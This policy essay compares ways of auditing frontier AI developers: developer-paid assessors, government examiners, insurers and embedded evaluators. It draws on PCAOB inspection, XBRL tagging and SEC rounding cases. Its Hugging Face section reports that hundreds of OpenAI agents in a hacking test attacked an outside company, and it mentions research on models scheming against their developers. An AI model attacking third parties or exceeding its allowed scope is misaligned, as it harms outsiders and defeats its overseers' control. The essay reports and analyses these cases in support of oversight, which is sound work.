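The FRONTIER Act would keep the accounting model, so developers would hire and pay their assessors, subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The best argument for this is that audits could start sooner, because they wouldn't require public money or a large new agency. Developers could also pick specialists who already understand their systems. Financial audits show that an auditor can do useful work even when paid by the company being audited.

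The small number of developers is the main weakness. An audit firm with six equally large clients gets about 17% of its revenue from each, a far larger share than Andersen got from Enron, so losing one would hurt the whole firm rather than just one office.

Some scholars want to give private checkers a larger role. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five approved verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully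 protect it.

Supporters of competing verifiers point out that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that verifiers competing for business would have a reason to develop better tests and keep them current. This is a weak argument for letting developers choose their verifiers, because competition tends to produce what customers want, and some customers want a lenient verifier. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A system of competing verifiers would need a regulator willing to revoke the licences of lenient ones.

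### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government staff. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a standing team to examine developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, alongside other teams that test the models. Examiners on a government salary don't depend on the developer for income, and a law can give them access that the developer can't withdraw.

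ARI expects the government to run short of staff as the number of developers and models grows. Private verifiers could then take over some of the compliance checks, in three phases:

1. The government does every examination.
2. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer each examine the developer in every area of risk.
3. One verifier chosen by the developer and another assigned by the government do so, while the government keeps a share of the examinations.

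The government would always decide for itself whether a framework is adequate. If two examinations of the same developer differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. This check resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat and would make a lenient verifier easier to spot.

Under ARI's proposal, developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would use it to pay the verifiers. The proposal would also require rotation and cap the share of revenue a verifier could get from one developer. The cap would have to be fairly loose, since a 10% limit would require a verifier to have at least ten clients, even if they all paid equal fees. These safeguards are closer to the Gujarat system than anything in the FRONTIER Act is, though the developer would still choose one of its two verifiers.

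Government examiners can also fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Examiners may come under political pressure too. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria", and the same administration could choose the examiners. ARI proposes published standards and quick access to the courts, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

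### Insurers with their own money at risk

The essay in AI Frontiers argues for mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a developer may have to pay for the damage with its own capital, while an auditor who approves a dangerous model still collects the fee.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) describes how car insurers try to reduce accidents by supporting safety training and using devices that record how customers drive. Insurers do this so they can pay fewer claims and offer lower premiums. They can learn from millions of car accidents, but they have no data on AI catastrophes.

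Suppose a developer must buy $1 billion of insurance. One insurer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, so its expected loss is $100,000. Another puts it at 1 in 100, so its expected loss is $10 million. Both would charge extra for uncertainty, but the developer would probably buy from the first, which is more likely to have underestimated the risk. The insurer's incentive to prevent damage also stops at the policy limit, because it loses $1 billion whether the damage is $1 billion or $10 trillion.

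Insurers have previously covered events with little history, usually by relying on expert estimates and limiting the cover. When the US nuclear industry was starting in 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million per reactor, so Congress added $500 million of government cover. Trout (2024) proposes similar government cover for AI, which would be compulsory and priced according to each developer's risk. The government would have to estimate that risk, and if it set the price too low, the cover could become a subsidy. Trout also acknowledges that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because even a government could not pay for those.

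AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another option, the catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer. If a catastrophe meets the bond's definition, they lose some or all of the money. The bond's price would reflect how risky investors think the developer is, but investors would start with the same limited evidence as an insurer.

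Insurers may also set prices without checking much about their customers. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

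Insurance looks more promising for smaller losses, such as damage from an agent that breaks into another company's systems. Insurers would build up a record of claims and could charge more to developers with repeated failures. For catastrophes, compulsory insurance would work better as a supplement to independent examination than as a replacement.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The White House accord does not define independence, so each developer negotiates its own terms with its evaluators. Desai wants assessors to at least disclose relevant commercial relationships before they begin.

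In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators and pointed to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had started to receive it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). The terms of access differ considerably.

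| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six staff, ongoing | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff OpenAI approves |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
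| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms for METR, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) covers the veto. These terms improve on those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

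OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but if the delay is long, the report could appear after OpenAI has replaced the model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

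An assessor's access to staff can also depend on the company being assessed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. According to the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently, according to its announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A financial auditor who needed management's approval to use an employee's warning would have trouble finding fraud.

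Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. This work may well be valuable, but under a rule like section 201, Goodfire could not audit the training it had helped to fix. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Anthropic has a similar problem with Accenture, a consulting firm that it also uses as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. SEC rules would bar an accounting firm from auditing a company with which it had such a material business relationship.

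METR has no such business with Anthropic, but its independence is still open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules might disqualify METR. The bigger difference from a bank examiner is that Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't send its examiners away. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, whereas examiners' findings on individual banks are usually confidential.

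### Who paid for the Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

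METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, and covered its own staff costs. But it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth, because the evidence included about 1,300 very long transcripts and AI agents did much of the reading. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied most of the evidence, the main tool for analysing it and the credits to run that tool.

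METR could probably have paid for the credits itself. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and $400,000 is less than 0.6% of that. But it would still have relied on OpenAI's models and the unusually high usage limits OpenAI allowed.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

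A central fund like ARI's would not have removed this pressure, because it came from OpenAI's power to decide whom to let in, not from fees. After a plane crash, US law gives federal investigators a right to the evidence, so they don't have to worry whether the airline will invite them back.

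## Licensing, inspecting and disciplining the auditors

Like air-crash investigators, the PCAOB can investigate without being invited. An audit firm that refuses to hand over its files can lose the right to audit public companies. Nobody yet has comparable power over the firms that would audit AI developers.

### From peer review to the PCAOB

Accounting firms used to check each other. After the railway company Penn Central collapsed in 1970, a congressional report recommended an independent body that would set auditing standards, review audits and publish its findings. The profession resisted, according to PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech by one of its board members, and Congress did not adopt the proposal. Instead, from 1977 the profession ran a peer review system in which one firm examined another's procedures and some of its files every three years.

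An audit firm had little reason to be harsh when reviewing a competitor that might later review it. None of the largest firms failed a review in about 25 years, and Deloitte's favorable review of Arthur Andersen appeared within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. The profession also paid for the board that oversaw the reviews, and in 2000 the profession refused to fund a special inquiry into auditors' independence.

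Sarbanes-Oxley gave the PCAOB four jobs:

- **Registration:** a firm must register before it audits a US public company. About 1,500 firms have done so.
- **Standards:** the board writes the rules for how auditors do their work.
- **Inspection:** it inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and the rest at least every three years.
- **Discipline:** it can fine firms and individuals, suspend them or bar them. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, went to KPMG's Dutch firm after hundreds of staff cheated on training exams.

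Only two of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may be certified accountants. Most of its funding comes from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. The SEC appoints the members, approves the board's budget and standards, and can overturn its penalties. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC can also dismiss members without showing cause.

### One inspection, from file to finding

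Suppose the PCAOB inspects the firm that audits the software company. Inspectors choose some audits at random and others because they look risky. A fast-growing company whose customers pay a year in advance is an obvious choice. The inspectors read the parts of the audit file where mistakes are most likely, such as revenue, rather than repeating the audit.

The file shows that the auditor took the October 1 start date from the contract. Nobody checked that the customer could use the software on that day. If the service began in November, the company earned $200,000 this year, not $300,000, and the $100,000 difference reaches its materiality threshold.

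The inspectors describe the problem to the firm in writing. The firm may point to evidence elsewhere in the file, but the inspectors will not accept an unsupported claim that somebody checked the date. If the finding stands, the firm gets a draft report and 30 days to comment. The PCAOB then publishes the report with the firm's reply. The report names the audit firm but calls its client something like "Issuer A", so the client's investors can't tell that the finding concerns their company.

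The firm must also decide whether it needs to do more work to support its opinion. It might ask the customer, learn that the service started on October 1, and confirm that the $300,000 was right.

If the inspectors find the same mistake in several audits, they may conclude that the firm trains or supervises its staff badly. That criticism goes in a second part of the report, which the law keeps private for 12 months. If the firm fixes the fault to the PCAOB's satisfaction within that time, the criticism stays private permanently. In 2011 the PCAOB published such criticisms of Deloitte for the first time, from a 2007 inspection.

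Keeping inspectors' criticisms private if firms fix the problems gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but it leaves clients with less information for choosing an auditor. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that firms' market shares did not respond to PCAOB reports, although clients had responded to peer reviews. Peer reviewers gave an overall verdict on a firm's quality controls, which the public part of a PCAOB report doesn't include. A weaker inspection system could therefore still give clients more useful information.

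### What the deficiency rate measures

In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of 803 public-company audits. Its main statistic is the share of reviewed audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

| Year of inspection | Audits with too little evidence |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

The four largest firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024.

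The 39% in the table is the share of inspected audits that were deficient, not the share of companies that published wrong accounts. Inspectors deliberately look for risky audits, so the sample does not represent all audits. A deficiency finding also concerns the auditor's evidence, and a company can get its figures right even if the auditor barely checks them. If 39 of 100 inspected audits were deficient and 5% of those 39 covered materially wrong accounts, about two companies would be in that group. The mix of inspected firms and audits also changes every year, so part of any rise or fall in the rate may come from which audits were selected.

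A critique published by the Cato Institute, whose author served on the board for more than four years, argues that deficiency rates are inflated. It notes that over the past decade companies have corrected their accounts less often while deficiencies have risen, and attributes the rise to inspectors penalising missing paperwork. That is a reasonable suspicion, but fewer corrections could also mean that more errors are going unnoticed. And an audit that skips a necessary test is deficient even if the accounts are correct.

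### Whether inspection improves audits

The best evidence on the effects of inspection comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies that sell shares in America need a registered auditor, but some governments let PCAOB inspectors in years before others did. China refused full access until 2022. Researchers can therefore compare inspected auditors with uninspected ones doing similar work.

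*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail, and reported more material weaknesses. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profit. *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality* (Krishnan, Krishnan and Song, 2017) compared companies before and after their foreign auditor's first inspection. Afterwards, a smaller part of reported profit came from unusual accounting adjustments, which managers can use to flatter results.

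These studies rely on indirect signs of quality. An auditor who fears inspectors may issue more warnings out of caution, some of them unnecessary. Countries that kept inspectors out may also differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the results mostly agree, and American evidence is consistent with them. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors criticised firms' work on internal controls, those firms gave more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts really were wrong.

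Some of the improvement may have come from bad auditors leaving. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley and judged them worse on average than those that stayed.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in more than half of the audits they reviewed in KPMG's 2014 inspection. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. Over the next two years, contacts still at the PCAOB also passed on lists of planned reviews. KPMG staff used one list to re-review audits before the inspectors arrived, while they could still add to the files.

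The scheme ended in 2017, when someone inside KPMG reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges that also covered cheating on training exams, and it kept its registration.

The people involved included the partner in charge of audit quality for the whole US firm. This is a problem for the Cato Institute's main proposal on inspections, which is that inspectors should look mostly at firms' quality-control systems and review fewer individual audits once a system proves effective. At KPMG, inspectors would have relied more on the department that was using the stolen lists. Inspecting quality controls can show why a firm keeps making the same mistake, but inspectors still need to review enough individual audits to know whether the controls work.

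An AI inspectorate would be at least as exposed to leaks, because it would have to recruit from the few organisations that understand frontier models, and its staff would probably go back to them.

### The attempt to abolish the board

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC. In June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision didn't qualify for the procedure that let the bill pass by a simple majority, and the Senate removed the provision.

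Supporters of the merger argue that the PCAOB can raise money without asking Congress and duplicates work the SEC could do. The Cato Institute reports that the board's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025. It also calculates that about 27% of the board's enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 dealt with minor matters such as late forms, and that these orders produced only 6% of the fines. Opponents worried that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and that foreign governments would have to negotiate access again. The enforcement figures support changing the board's priorities but give little reason to abolish it.

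The SEC then changed the board's membership without a new law. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to leave in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three other new members. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9%, leaving it about 27% above its level before the 40% increase.

Congress wrote the PCAOB into law, which protected its existence but not its leadership or priorities. An AI inspectorate inside the Commerce Department would have even less protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, and a new administration could replace both on its first day.

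### Five plans for licensing AI auditors

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act sets the most demanding test for entry. An applicant would have to submit an adequate plan and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise the Under Secretary on whether to license the applicant. IVOs would also report their funding sources and audit their staff's conflicts of interest.

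California passed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, became law in September and lets auditors apply for a voluntary designation as an independent verification organization (IVO). Some accounts still describe a standards commission, which legislators removed in August and which is absent from the enacted text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. The second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without doing so (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

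| | PCAOB | FRONTIER Act (bill) | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Registration with the board, on top of a state accounting licence | Independence and an adequate plan | Expertise, qualified staff and independence | Filing information and paying a fee |
| Routine inspection | Every one or three years | None, but Commerce can order a repeat assessment | None, but IVOs report yearly | None, but the state can investigate complaints |
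| Main grounds for losing status | Breaking the law or the standards, refusing to cooperate | Misleading plan, departing from it, lost independence, obsolete methods, failed models | Misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity | Any violation, after a chance to correct or contest it |
| Sanctions on the auditor | Fines, suspension, bars, loss of registration | Loss of licence | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal, referral to the attorney general |
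| Start | 2003 | Rules due 180 days after passage | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The FRONTIER Act has a good rule on obsolete methods that accounting lacks. An IVO would lose its licence if changes in technology made its methods useless for checking risk, even if it had followed them perfectly.

The rule on failed models is riskier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified did not achieve acceptable risk, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it can imagine, which would make the important ones harder to find. Unless there had been a disaster, deciding whether a model had failed would also require a second judgement under the same vague definition of acceptable risk.

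The bill would also shield IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The shield makes some sense, because few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could cost them $1 billion. But the section on IVOs sets no fines for them, so a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. The auditors who carry out the bill's compliance audits would not need a licence.

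None of this will apply to AI auditors soon. Attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked efforts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

AB 1405 makes it easy to become an auditor but sets useful rules of conduct. An auditor can't evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the developer, was materially involved in the subject of the audit within the past year. It must keep its evidence for ten years and may not punish staff who report it to the state. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints about them. An accounting firm and a technical laboratory could therefore do the same kind of audit but answer to different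 disciplinary bodies.

The registry may also exclude much of the work that matters for frontier AI. A covered audit has to concern compliance with state law, so an audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework should count. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report probably wouldn't count, because METR assessed the risk itself.

The Business Software Alliance also objected that the two laws would add to a patchwork of rules, but its member OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

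Connecticut's pilot is smaller, with a limit of five verifiers. The state's consumer protection department will approve the verifiers, who will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years and that companies can earn seals of approval. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to BABL AI, so Connecticut could have approved verifiers before California publishes its criteria. An outside institute will evaluate the results. That evaluation may be the pilot's most useful product, although companies with the least to hide will probably be the ones that volunteer.

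Virginia has only ordered a study. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Only the last plan, from Brundage and colleagues, is built around inspection. It proposes an "auditor of auditors" that would check AI auditors much as the PCAOB checks accounting firms, but it has no law behind it and no start date. All the enacted schemes put more effort into deciding who may audit than into checking what auditors do afterwards. The PCAOB does roughly the opposite, and the studies of foreign auditors suggest that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors behave.

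### Few developers, few auditors and no agreed method

One reason inspection is easier with few developers is that a modest team could review every file. If 12 developers each had a yearly compliance audit, and six of them also had two adequacy assessments a year, there would be 24 files, compared with the 803 audits the PCAOB sampled in 2024. Reviewing them all would mean there was no confidential selection list that someone could steal.

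The inspectorate could not hide the client's identity, though. Readers would recognize a developer whose model attacked Hugging Face even if the report used the label "Developer A". The inspectorate should name the developer and redact only details that are dangerous or commercially secret. That would make its reports more useful than the PCAOB's to anyone who relies on a particular safety disclosure.

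The cost per auditor could be high. California's government operations agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit evaluator might drop out. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it.

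Having few auditors is a more serious problem, because it weakens the threat to remove a bad one. The market could absorb the loss of 600 small accounting firms, but Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four large ones, and regulators have been reluctant to lose another. If three IVOs served all the largest AI developers and one lost its licence, the other two might not have the staff to take over its work, so the regulator would be tempted to accept a promise to improve instead of revoking the licence.

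A regulator whose only penalty is taking away a licence will often do nothing, so the threat of smaller penalties would be more credible. The regulator could fine an IVO, stop it from taking new clients, bar the person who led a bad assessment, or make it pay another assessor to repeat the work. The PCAOB already uses some of these penalties, and the FRONTIER Act should include them too.

The lack of a settled method limits what an inspector can conclude. A PCAOB inspector compares the auditor's work with a written standard. An AI inspector could check that an IVO followed its own plan, kept its evidence, stayed independent and reported its actual results, but would find no fault with a poor test run as planned. Such inspection could easily turn into the paperwork exercise that the Cato Institute complains about.

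Repeating some of the work would help. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a second team used the same protocol and got a very different score, somebody probably made a mistake. If it used a different method and reached a different conclusion, both teams may have done good work, and the regulator could publish the finding that the conclusion depends on the method. Over several years, these comparisons could become the basis for auditing standards.

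That is a good reason to start inspecting early, as long as inspectors do not claim to know more than they do. From the first year, they can discipline an auditor for inventing results, hiding a conflict of interest or ignoring its own plan. They should be much slower to punish an auditor for choosing a reasonable method that later proves wrong, because every auditor would then probably copy whatever method the regulator last approved.

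## Filing disclosures in a form that regulators can analyse

To compare several years of AI assessments, an inspector would have to search reports that can run to 200 pages and that each developer lays out differently. Readers of company accounts had the same problem until 2009, when the SEC began requiring companies to label their figures so that software could read them.

### One tagged figure

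The labels use XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a shared format for business data. XBRL US (2026), the non-profit that promotes it in America, describes it as a free standard that works with several common file types. FASB maintains the taxonomy, or list of labels, for company accounts. The taxonomy defines thousands of items and specifies, for example, whether each is an amount on a single date or over a period.

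Suppose the software company's annual report shows revenue of "4,800" in a table. A person works out what the number means from the headings around it, while software gets the same information from the tag.

| Part of the tag | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Revenue from contracts with customers |
| Company | Its SEC identification number |
| Period | January 1 to December 31 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Scale | Thousands, so the value is $4,800,000 |
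| Precision | Rounded to the nearest thousand |

An analyst can then collect the same item from thousands of companies in seconds. At first, companies tagged a separate copy of their accounts, but since 2018 the SEC has phased in a format that puts the tags in the document people read. The SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) counts 55 kinds of form under the main disclosure laws, of which 43 now require at least some machine-readable data.

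Software also checks the tags. It can find a missing date or a total that doesn't equal the sum of its parts, and companies can run many of these checks before they file. But the checks can't establish whether a figure is true. If the software company recorded the whole $1.2 million subscription in October, its accounts could still pass every check.

A company can create its own tag when no standard tag fits. This keeps unusual details, but software can't easily compare information under a tag that only one company uses. Debreceny and colleagues found in 2011 that about 40% of the custom tags in early filings were unnecessary because the taxonomy already had an equivalent. The EU reduces the problem by making companies link most custom tags to the closest standard tag with a broader meaning.

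### Errors, costs and gains

In a 2010 study of the first large companies to file, Debreceny and colleagues found errors in about a quarter of the filings. Some mistakes have persisted, and in September 2023 SEC staff published a sample letter for companies that tag the same share count with two very different values, apparently because one figure is in thousands. US rules don't require the auditor to check the tags.

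Small companies pay between $1,500 and $5,000 a year for outside help and software, and larger ones between $5,000 and $30,000, according to SEC estimates that XBRL US summarised in July. The software company already pays its auditor $200,000, so even $5,000 would add only 2.5%. Its staff would also have to spend time on the tags.

The evidence that investors gained is fairly good but not unanimous. SEC staff cite studies in which tagging made share prices reflect more information about each company and reduced the advantage of insiders and local investors. They also cite a contrary study by Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), which found that trading costs rose around the release of annual reports in the first year of tagging. This may be because large investors learned to use the data first. XBRL US says companies also benefited from lower audit fees and cheaper capital. Both organisations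 have a stake in the answer, because the SEC runs the programme and XBRL US promotes the format.

AI models can now read untagged reports, which weakens the case for tagging, but SEC staff say language models make fewer errors with structured data. A fixed form also makes omissions obvious. If a developer never states how many attempts it allowed on a virology test, no model can recover the number from the report, but a fixed form would show an empty field.

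### The missing 4s in earnings per share

Companies usually report earnings per share (EPS), their profit divided by the number of shares, to the nearest cent. Suppose the software company has 10 million shares and a quarterly profit of $544,000. That is 5.44 cents a share, which rounds down to 5. With another $6,000 of profit, it would earn 5.5 cents a share, which rounds up to 6. The $6,000 is about 1% of profit, well under the 5% rule of thumb for materiality, but it raises the published figure by a fifth. Managers could add that much to profit by slightly lowering their estimate of staff bonuses.

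Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, and Nadya Malenko, a doctoral student there, began looking for signs of this in 2007. If nobody adjusts the figures, each digit should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10% of the time. Their first study covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006 and found too few 4s, The Stanford Daily reported. They called the pattern "quadrophobia".

The 2014 version used 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies between 1980 and 2013 (Woodruff Sawyer's *The SEC, Your CFO, and Quadrophobia*). The digit 4 appeared only 8.5% of the time, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2018). The digits 2 and 3 were also rare, while 5 and above were too common. Chance is a very unlikely explanation with so many reports, and a quirk of arithmetic is unlikely because other financial figures didn't show the pattern.

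Drawing conclusions about one company is much harder. The consulting firm AlixPartners recounts that Dell reported no 4s from its first share sale in 1988 to 2006. Dell later restated several years of accounts, and in 2010 it settled SEC charges that it had used reserves to manipulate quarterly results. But a company has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of going 70 quarters without a 4 by luck, and the researchers had data on thousands of companies, so some could show the same pattern by chance. They warned against using the test to judge any single company.

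Checking for missing 4s works better as a way to choose which companies to examine. The published paper, *Quadrophobia* (2022) by Malenko, Grundfest and Yao Shen, found that a history of missing 4s predicts restatements, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits. The pattern was stronger where executives' pay depended more on the share price. Investors did not appear to see through the rounding.

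In November 2017, the SEC asked the carpet maker Interface in writing about its earnings-per-share calculations and rounding, according to *TILE Alert* (2020), a notice to investors from the law firm Johnson Fistel. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the SEC had sent queries to at least 10 companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb dates that report to June 22, 2018. SEC economists had also repeated parts of the study and found similar results, according to Fox Business' *SEC probes whether companies rounded up earnings*.

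The SEC (2020) announced the first two cases from its "EPS Initiative" on September 28, 2020, and a third followed in August 2021 (SEC, 2021). The SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022) describes the clearest example of rounding. Compliance Week reported a case against a maker of medical implants in August 2022, and the SEC (2023) charged Gentex, a car-parts maker, in February 2023.

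| Date | Company | Company's penalty | What the SEC alleged or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28, 2020 | Interface | $5 million | Made unsupported adjustments, often when it was about to miss analysts' forecasts |
| September 28, 2020 | Fulton Financial | $1.5 million | Kept an allowance that didn't fit its stated method, then reversed it to gain a cent in a weak quarter |
| August 24, 2021 | Healthcare Services Group | $6 million | Recorded the cost of legal settlements too late |
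| April 18, 2022 | Rollins | $8 million | Cut reserves by enough to round EPS up to the next cent |
| August 2022 | Surgalign | $2 million | Manipulated its financial statements |
| February 7, 2023 | Gentex | $4 million | Cut its estimate of bonuses without proper analysis and met the forecast |

These six companies paid $26.5 million in total. Only the Rollins announcement describes rounding up to the next cent, so the initiative evidently caught other ways of smoothing profit too. The SEC credits "risk-based data analytics" but doesn't explain its method or mention XBRL. The academic study can't have depended on XBRL, because most of its data predates 2009. The researchers needed the same figure for thousands of companies over many years. XBRL makes such data easier to collect, but the first cases still came 11 years after the researchers presented their findings in 2009.

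### What the AI laws require on format

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to provide the "summaries" in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". It doesn't define "summaries", and the word doesn't appear in its list of what the reports must contain. A developer might provide only a one-page overview in that format and leave the test results in an ordinary document.

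The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "machine-readable". It should adopt the definition in another federal law, which is a format that a computer can easily process without human help and without losing any meaning. The bill would allow, but not require, the Under Secretary of Commerce to set formats, so each developer could end up inventing its own labels.

Companies file their accounts in a single SEC database, EDGAR, but the bill would have developers publish transparency reports on their own websites. The Commerce Department would automatically receive a full copy only if the developer had redacted something or had released the model confidentially, so anyone analysing all the reports would have to collect the rest from developers' websites.

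California's law requires developers to publish their disclosures on their websites and allows a transparency report to be part of a longer document, such as a model card. It sets no file format. New York and Illinois, which largely follow California, don't appear to set one either. The EU Code lists what a Model Report must contain and provides a standard form for general facts about a model, but it doesn't require developers to tag evaluation results. Regulators could still ask for a common format when they design their filing systems.

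### A record for one evaluation result

Suppose a developer gives a model a 200-question virology test, and the model answers 124 correctly. The developer's framework sets the danger threshold at 65%. If there is already an agreed definition of each field, the developer could file the result like this.

| Field | Entry | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model M, version 5.1, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | Whether the developer released the model it tested |
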